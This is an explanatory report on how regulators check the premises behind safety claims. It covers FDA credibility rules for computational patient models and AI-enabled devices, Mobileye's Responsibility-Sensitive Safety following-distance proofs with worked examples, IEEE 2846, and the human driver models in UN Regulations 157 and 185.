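FDA treats decision consequence as essentially equivalent to risk in ISO 14971, so it recommends considering how likely the harm is as well as how severe. This is sensible, but a developer with an optimistic estimate of the probability of harm can use it to justify weaker evidence for its model, so a reviewer should check that estimate first.

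Under the central rule of V&V 40, as *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* explains, a model needs more credibility when the model risk is higher. The developer sets credibility goals by choosing a level of rigor for each part of the evidence. For the number of pumps to test, the levels might be one, several, or enough for a statistical conclusion. Given the high consequence, the heart pump's developer should probably choose the last. The developer then explains why the planned evidence would be enough, and the FDA recommends asking for its feedback on the plan before starting. Agreeing on a target in advance makes it harder for the developer to pick a more convenient one after seeing the results.

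Verification checks whether the computer solves the model's equations correctly, which requires no real-world measurements. The software divides the space inside the pump into small cells, and smaller cells should give a more accurate result. If the developer halves the cell size twice and the predicted peak stress goes from 118 to 124 and then to 125 pascals, the small last change suggests that little numerical error remains. The developer also tests the software on problems with known answers to find programming mistakes.

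Validation checks whether the equations describe reality. The developer measures the flow in a transparent copy of the pump, calculates the stress, and gets a peak of 140 pascals against the simulated 125. Whether a difference of 15 is acceptable depends on how close the pump comes to the threshold of 200 pascals. The simulated peak is 75 pascals below it, so the error hardly matters. If the simulation had predicted 190, an error of the same size would put the true stress at 205, above the threshold. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* proposed comparing the error with the margin, and FDA has since turned the idea into a tool, *A “Threshold based” Approach to Determining an Acceptance Criterion for Model Validation* (2025). The method gives a developer less room to call an error "small", but it works only if the threshold is right.

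The last check is applicability, or how closely the validation tests resemble the intended use. If the developer measured the flow at 4 liters a minute with a clear liquid, it has to explain why the model's agreement with those measurements should also hold for blood at 6. It might repeat the measurements at the higher flow, or show that a liquid as thick as blood gives the same result. Without a good explanation, the validation supports the model only under test conditions that no patient will be in.

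Finally, the developer reviews whether the evidence it obtained is adequate and writes a report on the model's credibility, separate from the simulation results. It may argue that the evidence is good enough even if it missed some of its goals. The guidance doesn't set a required level for any particular device, so much depends on whether FDA reviewers are willing to reject a weak argument.

The agency has also produced its own test data by having several laboratories measure the flow and blood damage in two simplified devices, a nozzle and a blood pump. More than 20 independent groups tried to predict the results. Malinauskas (2017) reports that the predicted flow speeds differed from the measured ones most often where the flow separates from the walls, for example just after the nozzle's narrow throat. A developer whose device has a similar shape could expect questions about that region.

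Choosing the wrong equations can cause far larger errors than running a coarse simulation. Dirkes (2026) compared ways of predicting hemolysis in the same two devices. The widely used power-law models, which calculate blood damage from stress, were wrong by several orders of magnitude. A model of how cells stretch and leak hemoglobin through pores in their membranes gave results within the standard deviation of the measurements. The comparison covered only two devices, and the better model might do worse on a third. But a developer that predicted blood damage with a power law could pass every verification check and still be wrong by a factor of 1,000. A reviewer could discover this error by using public measurements, without relying on tests that the developer selected.

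V&V 40 implicitly assumes that developers can validate a model with controlled laboratory tests. That is often impossible for a model of a patient, so the FDA's guidance also accepts comparisons with animals, individual patients or populations. In a population comparison, no simulated patient has to match a real person, but the simulated group should vary as real patients do.

### How simulated patients replaced animals

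People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin controller, often called an artificial pancreas, reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and decides how much insulin a pump should deliver. Too much insulin can cause low blood glucose (hypoglycemia), which can lead to unconsciousness or death. Developers used to test controllers on animals before trying them on people. In 2008, the FDA accepted a computer simulator as a substitute for those animal trials.

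The simulator came from the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova in Italy. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* describes its four parts: a simulated patient, a sensor with realistic errors, a controller and an insulin pump. A developer can replace the controller with its own and leave the other parts unchanged. *Diabetes Technology* reports that the simulator runs a full day of treatment in under two seconds.

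The simulated patient is a set of differential equations that track glucose and insulin as they move through the body. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* describes a version with 13 equations and 36 parameters that vary between patients. The original equations came largely from experiments in which about 200 people without diabetes ate meals containing traceable forms of glucose. The researchers adjusted some of the parameter averages for type 1 diabetes but assumed that patients varied in much the same way as healthy people. They then drew parameters at random to create 100 simulated adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, as *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* explains.

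The 2008 version underestimated hypoglycemia, so a controller that gave too much insulin would look safer than it was. In 2013, the developers changed how simulated insulin acts when glucose is already low and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

They had also designed the simulator for single meals. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that in the 2008 and 2013 versions, a meal had the same effect at breakfast as at dinner. Real patients respond to insulin differently over the day, and in many of them glucose rises in the early morning. A 2017 version added both effects, and its simulated glucose levels closely matched sensor data from real patients.

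Old versions of a simulator can stay in use after a revision. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies*, a study of a new type of sensor, used a commercial version with 33 simulated patients and no daily variation in their response to insulin. The study states this as "Assumption 1" and warns that it limits what simulations of several meals can show, which tells a regulator which result to doubt. Exercise can lower glucose sharply, but the UVA/Padova simulator did not model physical activity, so *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* used a different simulator, based on data from 20 patients.

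These errors were tolerable partly because the FDA had accepted the simulator only for the stage before human trials. *Diabetes Technology* stresses that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people. Simulations are useful for rejecting bad controllers and for testing controllers in extreme situations that would be unethical to create in a patient. If a controller passes because of a flaw in the simulator, doctors supervising the first human trial still have a chance to notice and give the patient sugar. In the earlier inequality, this supervision lowers the chance of harm when a premise is false.

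The simulator's use has widened. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* notes that the FDA also accepts it in place of preclinical trials for certain types of insulin and for glucose sensors. Under V&V 40, each of these is a new context of use, so evidence that the model works for controllers does not automatically apply to it.

A shared academic simulator has advantages over a developer's own. Many research groups have used the UVA/Padova model and published its faults, and a company cannot quietly adjust the simulated patients until its controller passes. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes a model from the pump maker Medtronic, which used it to complement animal tests, and another from Cambridge University. A regulator would have more reason to check whether Medtronic's simulated patients suited its own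 pumps.

But if a shared model underestimates hypoglycemia, every controller tested on it will look safer than it is. Developers may also tune their controllers to the model's 300 simulated patients. The academics had some stake in the results too, since the Virginia group designed its own controllers. Comparing results from the UVA/Padova and Cambridge models would be a useful check, as would comparing results from different traffic simulators used to test automated vehicles, though two models based on similar data could share the same mistake.

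### Assumptions behind AI-enabled devices

The FDA's 2023 guidance on simulations does not cover standalone machine-learning models, which learn patterns from data instead of starting from physical laws. For example, a program that finds strokes in brain scans has no equations for blood flow that a reviewer could check. The main premise of the argument for its safety is that the patients it is used on will resemble those in its test data.

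In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that deals with this premise. It recommends that developers explain where their training and test data came from, how well the data represent the intended patients, and how they kept the two sets apart. It also recommends that they describe how they determined the correct answer for each test case, because experts who label scans can be wrong or disagree. Developers should also describe the equipment that supplies the device's inputs, what users should do with its outputs, and the device's known limitations. Like the pump guidance, these recommendations are not binding.

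The draft also recommends reporting performance for relevant subgroups, which can expose a premise that an average hides. Suppose a program detects 97% of strokes on scanners from one manufacturer and 80% on scanners from another. If 90% of the test scans came from the first, the overall figure is about 95%, but the program would detect only 80% of strokes at a hospital that owns only the second type.

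Even a representative test set goes out of date as hospitals' scanners, patients and treatments change. The draft guidance encourages developers to plan how they will monitor performance after release, and in September 2025 the FDA asked the public for advice on how to measure it in practice. Developers can also get advance approval for certain changes, such as retraining a model on scans from a new machine. They must describe each planned change, the tests it must pass and its possible effects. This avoids a new submission for every update but adds the premise that tests chosen today will still catch the ways a future version could fail.

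The FDA does not review all medical AI. A 2016 law exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals from the agency's authority if the professionals can independently review the basis for the advice and are not meant to rely primarily on it. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify. In January 2026, the agency revised its guidance on this exemption and said it would not enforce its requirements against some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption depends on what the developer intends users to do, so a product can qualify even if busy doctors usually accept its advice without checking.

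## Automated vehicles: bounds on what other drivers will do

Boeing could count on trained pilots, but the developer of an automated car has to make assumptions about strangers in other cars, who might brake or swerve at any moment. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and automated driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which puts numbers on these assumptions. They proved that a car following the RSS rules never causes a collision, given bounds on reaction time, acceleration and braking.

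### The safe following distance

RSS formalizes five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. The first rule leads to a formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes while the rear car is still speeding up:

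d = [v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)]₊

- d is the smallest safe gap between the two cars.
- v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time, before it starts to brake.
- a is the most that the rear car accelerates during the response time.
- b₁ is the least that the rear car brakes afterward.
- b₂ is the hardest that the front car brakes.
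- [ ]₊ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. A developer can test its own car to find ρ, a and b₁, but b₂ describes a car the developer knows nothing about.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the gap falls below d, the rear car has time ρ to respond, and must then brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The formula guarantees that the cars do not collide in the meantime. The same reasoning applies each time the gap falls below d again. This simple version also assumes that the front car never rolls backward.

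### Two valid proofs and one crash

Suppose both cars are traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it accelerates at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. In the worst case, it covers 15.25 meters and reaches 31 m/s before braking, then needs another 31²/8, or about 120.1 meters, to stop.

If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 30²/16, or about 56.3 meters, before stopping, and the safe gap is about 79 meters. If it brakes at no more than 6 m/s², it travels at least 75 meters, and the safe gap is about 60 meters. Both gaps follow from their premises by the same steps, and a computer checking the proofs would accept both.

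If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², a car 79 meters behind it stops just in time, but one 60 meters behind hits it at 12 m/s (about 27 miles an hour). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that if the front car exceeds the assumed bound, the proof "breaks" and there might be an accident.

The larger gap has the same weakness. The chipmaker Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, publishes an open-source RSS library and explains its default values in *Parameter Discussion*. The library assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², a rule of thumb from German driving schools, although Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². According to IEEE (2022), a professional body that writes engineering standards, German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². The table shows the gap each bound requires in the example, and the speed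 of any impact if the front car brakes at 8 or 12 m/s².

| Assumed hardest braking | Safe gap | Impact if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² | Impact if it brakes at 12 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 60 m | 12 m/s | 17 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 79 m | None | 12 m/s |
| 10 m/s² | 90 m | None | 8 m/s |
| 12 m/s² | 98 m | None | None |

The rear car may brake harder than the proof assumes. From 60 meters behind, it could still stop in time by braking at about 4.7 m/s² instead of 4. A cautious assumption about the developer's own car can therefore make up for a careless one about the car ahead, but this margin disappears if the developer raises b₁ to shorten the gap.

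### A case the formula missed

In a project that Intel funded, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*) found that the formula can fail when the rear car has better brakes than the front car. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, with the other values as before, the formula gives a safe gap of zero. It compares only where the cars stop, so in the calculation the rear car can pass through the front car and still stop behind it.

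The original proof rules this case out by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. But that assumption appears partway through the proof, not in the stated result, so a regulator who read only the formula would have missed it. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for the missing case. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formally proved that the RSS safety conditions are optimal. Work like this can find errors in the formula, but it can't establish how hard another driver will brake.

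### Cautious bounds and usable driving

If there is no bound on how hard the front car can brake, the rear car must treat it as stationary, and the gap in the example grows to 135 meters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this approach because it would make normal traffic impossible. Intel reports that German drivers customarily leave a gap in meters equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 54 meters at 108 km/h. The 60-meter gap is therefore close to how people already drive, while other drivers will probably pull into a 98-meter gap.

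Intel chose some defaults to keep traffic moving. Two 2-meter-wide cars in adjacent 3-meter lanes each have only half a meter between their side and the lane line. To let them pass each other, Intel assumes that neither accelerates sideways at more than 0.2 m/s², though it acknowledges that much higher values are physically possible.

Road conditions make a single bound even harder to choose. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps at 25 m/s for different braking abilities. The gaps ranged from 1.4 meters, when the rear car brakes very well and the front car poorly, to 727 meters, when the rear car is on ice and the front car has good grip. They propose dividing the operating conditions into small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hills, each with its own bounds and proof. The car then needs a smaller gap on a dry road, but it has to recognize which region it is in, because the proof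 for a dry road does not apply if the car hits a patch of ice.

### What "never causes" leaves out

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* promises that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident". No proof could promise that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a highway cannot stop other cars from hitting it. RSS instead defines responsibility by interpreting the duty of care in tort law, the law on compensation for harm. Under that definition, a driver who responds properly is not responsible for the crash.

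The choice of bound therefore also affects who is blamed for a crash. In the earlier example, the car 60 meters behind followed its rules and still hit the car in front at 12 m/s. Under RSS with a bound of 6 m/s², it did not cause that crash, although a police officer might conclude that it did.

Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, describes a robotaxi that brakes more sharply than people do, so human drivers keep running into it. It might have twice the crash rate of a human driver without ever being at fault. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² for a plastic bag would fit this description, because the driver behind is supposed to allow for braking at 8 m/s². The fifth RSS rule helps somewhat by requiring a car to avoid crashes that would be someone else's fault, but developers have little reason to improve at this if safety is measured only by at-fault crashes. Koopman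 would count all deaths per mile, and measure at-fault crashes separately once someone independent can assign blame.

RSS also assumes that the measured speeds and distances are correct. If the sensors report a gap of 79 meters when the actual gap is 71, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 8 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing in a separate part of their model. They aim for fewer than one fatality per billion hours, and claim that redundant sensing systems can support this target with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

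That saving depends on the systems failing independently. Suppose each of two systems has a 1 in 30,000 chance of missing a hazard in any hour. If their failures are independent, both will miss a hazard in the same hour about once every 900 million hours. But if 1% of one system's failures happen in fog that also blinds the other, both will fail together about once every 3 million hours.

Mistakes about road grip can be worse than mistakes about the driver ahead. If worn brakes or a wet road reduce the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², it needs a gap of 119 meters. If it follows at 79 meters and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it would hit the front car at more than 15 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the bounds can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues point out that grip can also differ between two cars on the same stretch of road, for example when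 the front car brakes on a cleared tire track and the rear car is on ice.

### The blanks in IEEE 2846

In April 2022, IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on what a safety model must assume about other road users. Carmakers, suppliers, universities and governments helped write it. The standard lists the movements that matter in each of several common situations, such as following a car or approaching an intersection with a blocked view. When one car follows another, the only item on the list is β(t) ≤ β_max, meaning the front car's braking β never exceeds some maximum. For a pedestrian crossing the road, a model needs maximums for walking speed, rate of turning and response time.

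The standard gives no values for these maximums. They must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behavior, which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", but it doesn't specify what rate is credible. IEEE's working group also reviewed 30 documents on how road users move. The top pedestrian speeds reported in those documents included 1.8 m/s for walking, 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers and 12.4 m/s for running. At those speeds, someone standing 5 meters from a car's path could reach it in 2.8, 1.1 or 0.4 seconds. All three speeds are possible, and the developer decides which is credible enough to plan for.

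*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine its assumptions and does not specify how those assumptions should depend on the operating conditions. Where no regulator refines them, the developer does, much as a Common Criteria vendor without a protection profile writes its own list of threats. According to IEEE's working group page, the standard does not cover perception and prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the overall system. The group has since published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to find and validate values for a particular use.

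According to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), the standard also has no procedure for assessing conformity and does not guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe around each other. One company could assume that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s² while another builds cars that brake at 8 m/s², and both could conform.

### Bounds from recorded driving

A developer can look for values for these bounds in recordings of real traffic. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the IEEE method to almost three hours of drone video showing 1,124 vehicles on a German university campus with a 50 km/h speed limit. They took the most extreme movement in each situation as the bound and offered the results to designers of automated vehicles.

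In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was 2.01 m/s². With that value as the bound, a speed of 50 km/h and the other values from the earlier example, the original RSS formula gives a safe gap of zero, and the corrected version gives 1.5 meters. A bound of 8 m/s² gives 23 meters. By the 3/n rule, 328 cases without harder braking show only that harder braking happens in less than about 1% of cases, even if the cases are independent. Emergency stops are rare, so a few hours of calm traffic may not include any.

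The same recordings can still disprove a bound that is too low. Certad and colleagues measured sideways accelerations of up to 1.18 m/s² in passing vehicles, about six times Intel's default, so the default was false as a bound on how drivers move. These vehicles were not necessarily close to a collision, because a brief peak moves a car less than the two seconds of steady acceleration in Intel's calculation.

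Near-crashes are more informative than ordinary traffic. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) used 6,146 recordings of cars following each other on Shanghai freeways, including 223 near-crashes. They considered RSS too conservative, so they replaced the assumed maximum acceleration of the rear car with its actual acceleration a moment earlier, and added a fixed gap for cars at a standstill. In simulation, RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe than they were with human drivers. With one of the two controllers tested, the modified version raised the average shortest time to collision in most near-crashes from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds.

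Their change to the acceleration premise would cut the gap in the earlier example by up to 8 meters. Intel considered and rejected a similar change, partly because a car can speed up unintentionally, for instance on a downhill slope.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian Safety in an Automated Driving Environment*, adjusted RSS for pedestrians using nearly 400 conflicts from 8,000 trips in Shanghai. In simulated crossings, the adjusted model was safer than both automatic emergency braking and the human drivers. An algorithm chose its parameter values to balance safety against excess caution, so they don't measure what pedestrians do. A regulator would want to see the values tested on conflicts that weren't used to choose them.

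*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting traffic, estimates braking and acceleration limits from vehicles' recent movements, partly to avoid excess caution. That makes sense for forecasting, but a safety proof must account for what the driver ahead could do, and a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes can still brake hard.

Some values are assumed rather than taken from the data. Elli (2021) fitted RSS to recorded driving and got a response time of 1.92 seconds, then replaced it with 0.5 seconds, the assumed figure for an automated vehicle. Computers probably react faster than people, but this change alone cuts the gap in the earlier example from 148 to 79 meters, so a developer should have to show that its car responds in half a second.

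### Mobileye's case for negotiable bounds

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set the bounds, because the bounds determine what every driver may assume about other drivers. *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017), by Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, presents RSS as a way to start discussing the bounds among carmakers and regulators. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says the bounds strike a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Mobileye gives the example of a street lined with parked cars, where the safest vehicle would crawl along in case a child on an electric bike shot out. Human drivers don't do that, because society accepts some risk in exchange for getting places.

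The company also argues that the alternatives are worse. Road tests alone would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes fewer than one fatality per billion hours, and the developer would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Simulation needs a model of human drivers that is just as hard to validate. More recently, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) said that a car should fail no more often than human drivers do, and that its provider should be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

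Mobileye is right that a written bound is easier to regulate than a hidden one. A regulator can compare an assumed braking limit of "no more than 8 m/s²" with how hard cars on sale can brake, but it can't easily check the assumptions a neural network has learned. But if the developer still chooses the bound, writing it down doesn't open it to negotiation, and a company that sells automated driving benefits from bounds that keep its cars moving and put the blame on others. Regulators can also define a model driver themselves, and *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares RSS with such models from UN rules.

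### Safe "modulo assumptions"

Some supporters of formal methods see cars as a good place to start proving physical systems safe, provided that everyone calls the result safe "modulo assumptions", meaning safe if the proof's assumptions hold. They would start with a verified kernel like seL4, which rules out certain software faults, and add measured failure rates for the sensors and brakes. RSS would define responsible driving. A neural network could drive the car, with a small verified program blocking any command that broke the RSS rules. The result would be a conditional guarantee about crashes that the car causes.

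Skeptics doubt that these pieces fit together. Measured failure rates come from conditions that engineers have tested, and nobody can guarantee that a vision system will recognize something unlike anything in its training data, such as a new kind of scooter. If the program that blocks commands stops everything that might lead to a crash, the car will barely move, but if it allows normal driving, the developer may be unable to prove that the permitted commands are safe. RSS avoids this problem only by assuming bounds on what others will do.

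Supporters reply that nobody expects a careful human driver to be safe from every reckless stranger, so the proof needs to cover only the narrower duty not to cause crashes. That is a good answer for a drunk driver who swerves across the road, but it is less convincing for ice, strange objects or a child who runs out from behind a parked car, because people expect careful drivers to allow for those.

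Both sides can agree to measure progress by how far developers weaken their assumptions. By that measure, raising the assumed limit on the front car's braking from 6 to 12 m/s² is progress, though at 30 m/s it requires each car to leave about 37 meters more space ahead of it.

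## Automated vehicles: driver models set by regulators and by manufacturers

Mobileye wants regulators to decide what automated cars may assume about other drivers. Two United Nations regulations differ in who defines a closely related premise, namely what a competent and careful human driver could have done to avoid a crash. UN Regulation 157 contains two mathematical models of such a driver. UN Regulation 185, which governments adopted in June 2026, holds automated cars to the same standard but leaves manufacturers to work out what it means in practice. The regulators' models are easier to compare and check, but when researchers tried them on real near-crashes, one braked too late and the other probably too early.

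### Preventable crashes under Regulation 157

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on a highway until they reach their limits and ask the driver to take over. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) version that took effect in January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. The regulation's central rule is that the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

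An annex explains how to tell which collisions are preventable in three scenarios:

- Cut-in: another vehicle suddenly merges in front of the automated car.
- Cut-out: the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane and exposes a slow or stationary one.
- Deceleration: the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes.

An engineer describes a case with numbers, such as the speeds of the two vehicles, the gap between them and how fast the other vehicle moves sideways. A simulation then puts a model driver in the automated car's place. If the model driver crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable; otherwise, the automated car must avoid it too. The annex offers two model drivers, and the table gives their main parameters for a dry road with good grip.

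| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to respond when | The other vehicle is more than 0.375 m from the center of its lane, or brakes harder than 5 m/s² | Either of two risk scores rises above zero |
| Perception time | 0.4 s | None |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Gentle braking | None | Up to 4 m/s² |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Hardest braking it expects from the other vehicle | Not used | 7 m/s² |

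Suppose the automated car is traveling at 30 m/s when a car doing 20 m/s starts to cut in. Model 1 takes 1.15 seconds to perceive the danger and start braking, and the gap shrinks by 11.5 meters in that time. It reaches full braking 0.6 seconds later, and the gap shrinks by about another 9.5 meters before it slows to 20 m/s. The crash is therefore preventable if the gap was more than about 21 meters when the other car strayed 0.375 meters from the center of its lane.

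Model 2, called the Fuzzy Safety Model, can also slow down in anticipation. It compares how long the other car would take to close the sideways gap with how long the automated car would take to pass it. If the slower car is 30 meters ahead and 1.5 meters to the side, and is drifting closer at 0.5 m/s, it would close the gap in 3 seconds. The automated car needs about 4 seconds to pass, so model 2 starts to brake at 4 m/s². Model 1 does not brake yet, because in a cut-in it brakes only when a collision is less than 2 seconds away, and this one is 3 seconds away.

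Model 2 decides when a gap is too small using much the same calculation as RSS, including a bound on how hard the other vehicle can brake. UNECE sets this bound at 7 m/s², lower than Intel's 8 and the 10 in German rules. The main text of the regulation is stricter. It requires the automated car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in too close.

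The main text also gives a formula for cut-ins by slower vehicles. It applies if the other vehicle keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The automated car must then avoid the crash if

time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in m/s, and the clock starts when the other vehicle's front tire is 0.3 meters over the lane line. This matches a system that reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². With a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 meters.

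The car must also assume that, when its sensors detect no vehicle approaching in the lane it is about to enter, one is just out of range and traveling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. This premise is sometimes false even though a regulator chose it, because some drivers exceed 160 km/h on stretches of German autobahn with no speed limit.

### A test on 38 near-crashes

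UNECE's annex gives no source for the numbers in model 1. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, found some of the background in a document from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. This suggests that industry influenced the choice of numbers. They could find no published test of either model on crashes or near-crashes, so they ran one.

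Their data came from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers driving their usual routes for up to three years. The researchers started with 685 cut-ins that had led to a crash or near-crash. Earlier work had reviewed the first 209 near-crashes with complete data. After dropping cases with poor video, very low speeds, distracted drivers, or drivers who steered instead of braking, the researchers were left with 38.

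For each near-crash, the study reconstructed the paths of both cars from video and radar. It then removed the driver's reaction by holding the car's speed constant from the moment the driver began to slow down. The other car followed its original path, and one of the model drivers controlled the braking. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 near-crashes would have become crashes.

Model 1 crashed in three cases where the real drivers did not. It braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 cases in which it braked, and the median difference across the 34 was half a second. In the earlier example, a driver who reacted half a second sooner than model 1 could avoid the crash from a gap of 16 meters instead of 21, yet the regulation would treat any crash from a gap between 16 and 21 meters as unpreventable.

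The delay occurs because Model 1 uses only the other car's distance from the center of its lane and has a fixed response time. Real drivers react faster when the other car swerves across quickly, and in all three crashes it was moving sideways relatively fast.

Model 2 avoided every crash but braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 cases, with a median difference of 0.7 seconds. In five cases it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. This caution could make the regulation too strict. If model 2 slows for a small drift that a careful person would ignore, it may then avoid a crash from a sudden cut-in that the person could not avoid, and that crash would count as preventable under the regulation.

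The comparison overstates how well human drivers perform, because the researchers selected only near-crashes, in which the driver by definition avoided a collision. The drivers were also mostly young (66% were under 35), and the test covered only cut-ins. But model 1 reacted slowly to fast swerves because of its design, not because of how the cases were selected. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the models need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them.

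### The Joint Research Centre's preferred model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre designed model 2 to fix a weakness in the earlier models, which treat a driver as either doing nothing or braking fully. Real drivers often ease off when they sense trouble. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) compared model 2 with RSS and the two models then in Regulation 157. In that comparison, anticipation made far more crashes preventable, and the Joint Research Centre's own model was the best of the four at sorting real traffic. UNECE later added it to the regulation.

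The researchers who built the winning model also ran the comparison, using data from ordinary driving on German highways. Olleja and colleagues point out that such data mainly show how a model behaves in uneventful traffic. Even there, model 2 often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane line. The Joint Research Centre doesn't sell cars, so it had no commercial reason to favor its own model. But researchers can overrate their own work, so a regulation needs a test by someone else.

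The simulated scenarios also rest on premises. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, by Erwin de Gelder and colleagues, examined how engineers reduce real traffic to a few numbers for Regulation 157. The choice of numbers changed the results considerably, and the size of the change depended on the scenario, the driver model and the measure of success. Other choices gave results closer to those from the original recordings. In three of Olleja and colleagues' 38 cases, for example, the other car sped up while cutting in, so model 1 never needed to brake. A simulation that gave that car a constant speed would have made the situation more dangerous than it was.

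A regulation can therefore specify the model driver exactly and still leave a developer useful choices. Annex 3 describes the models as guidance and has no rule for cases where their results differ. If model 1 crashes and model 2 doesn't, a manufacturer would prefer model 1.

### Regulation 185 and the manufacturer's own comparator

In June 2026, governments adopted two sets of rules for any system that can do all the driving in its intended operating conditions, including robotaxis in cities. The two sets have the same technical content but different legal force. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law-firm blog, Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, such as the EU members and Japan, which recognize one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Twelve parties voted for the template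 on June 24 and three abstained, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

Under these rules, a manufacturer needs more than a car that drives well. It must have a safety case and an externally audited safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. It must also monitor its cars on the road and report on their safety. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) includes a March session report in which Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on these elements than on pass/fail tests.

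An automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulation 157 turns this phrase into reaction times and braking rates. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposed change to the draft guidance for the new rules. The change describes the phrase as a general concept. The manufacturer would explain how it determined and applied the standard, and how it allowed for differences between countries. It could combine several approaches, with none presumed better than the others.

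GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document dated November 13, 2026, which the UN working party on automated vehicles submitted for that month's session. The document is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently, and it covers subjects such as the structure of a safety case and the evidence manufacturers can offer. Such guidance can narrow a manufacturer's choices in practice, but the obligation comes from the regulation's broader wording.

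Under the proposal, a manufacturer can, for example, compare its car with a reference driver like those in Regulation 157, or use a behavior-based approach, which presumably means checking whether the car drives as a careful person would. It may also use data on how a population of drivers performs, if it selects and interprets the data appropriately.

The choice of human drivers for comparison can decide whether an automated car appears safe enough. Suppose the car has two injury crashes per million kilometers. It looks safer than human drivers if all drivers in the same area average three, but less safe if the comparison is limited to sober, attentive drivers, who average 1.5. An assessor should reject the first comparison because it includes drunk and distracted drivers, who are not competent and careful. But the manufacturer can still pick the most favorable of several honest estimates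 for attentive drivers.

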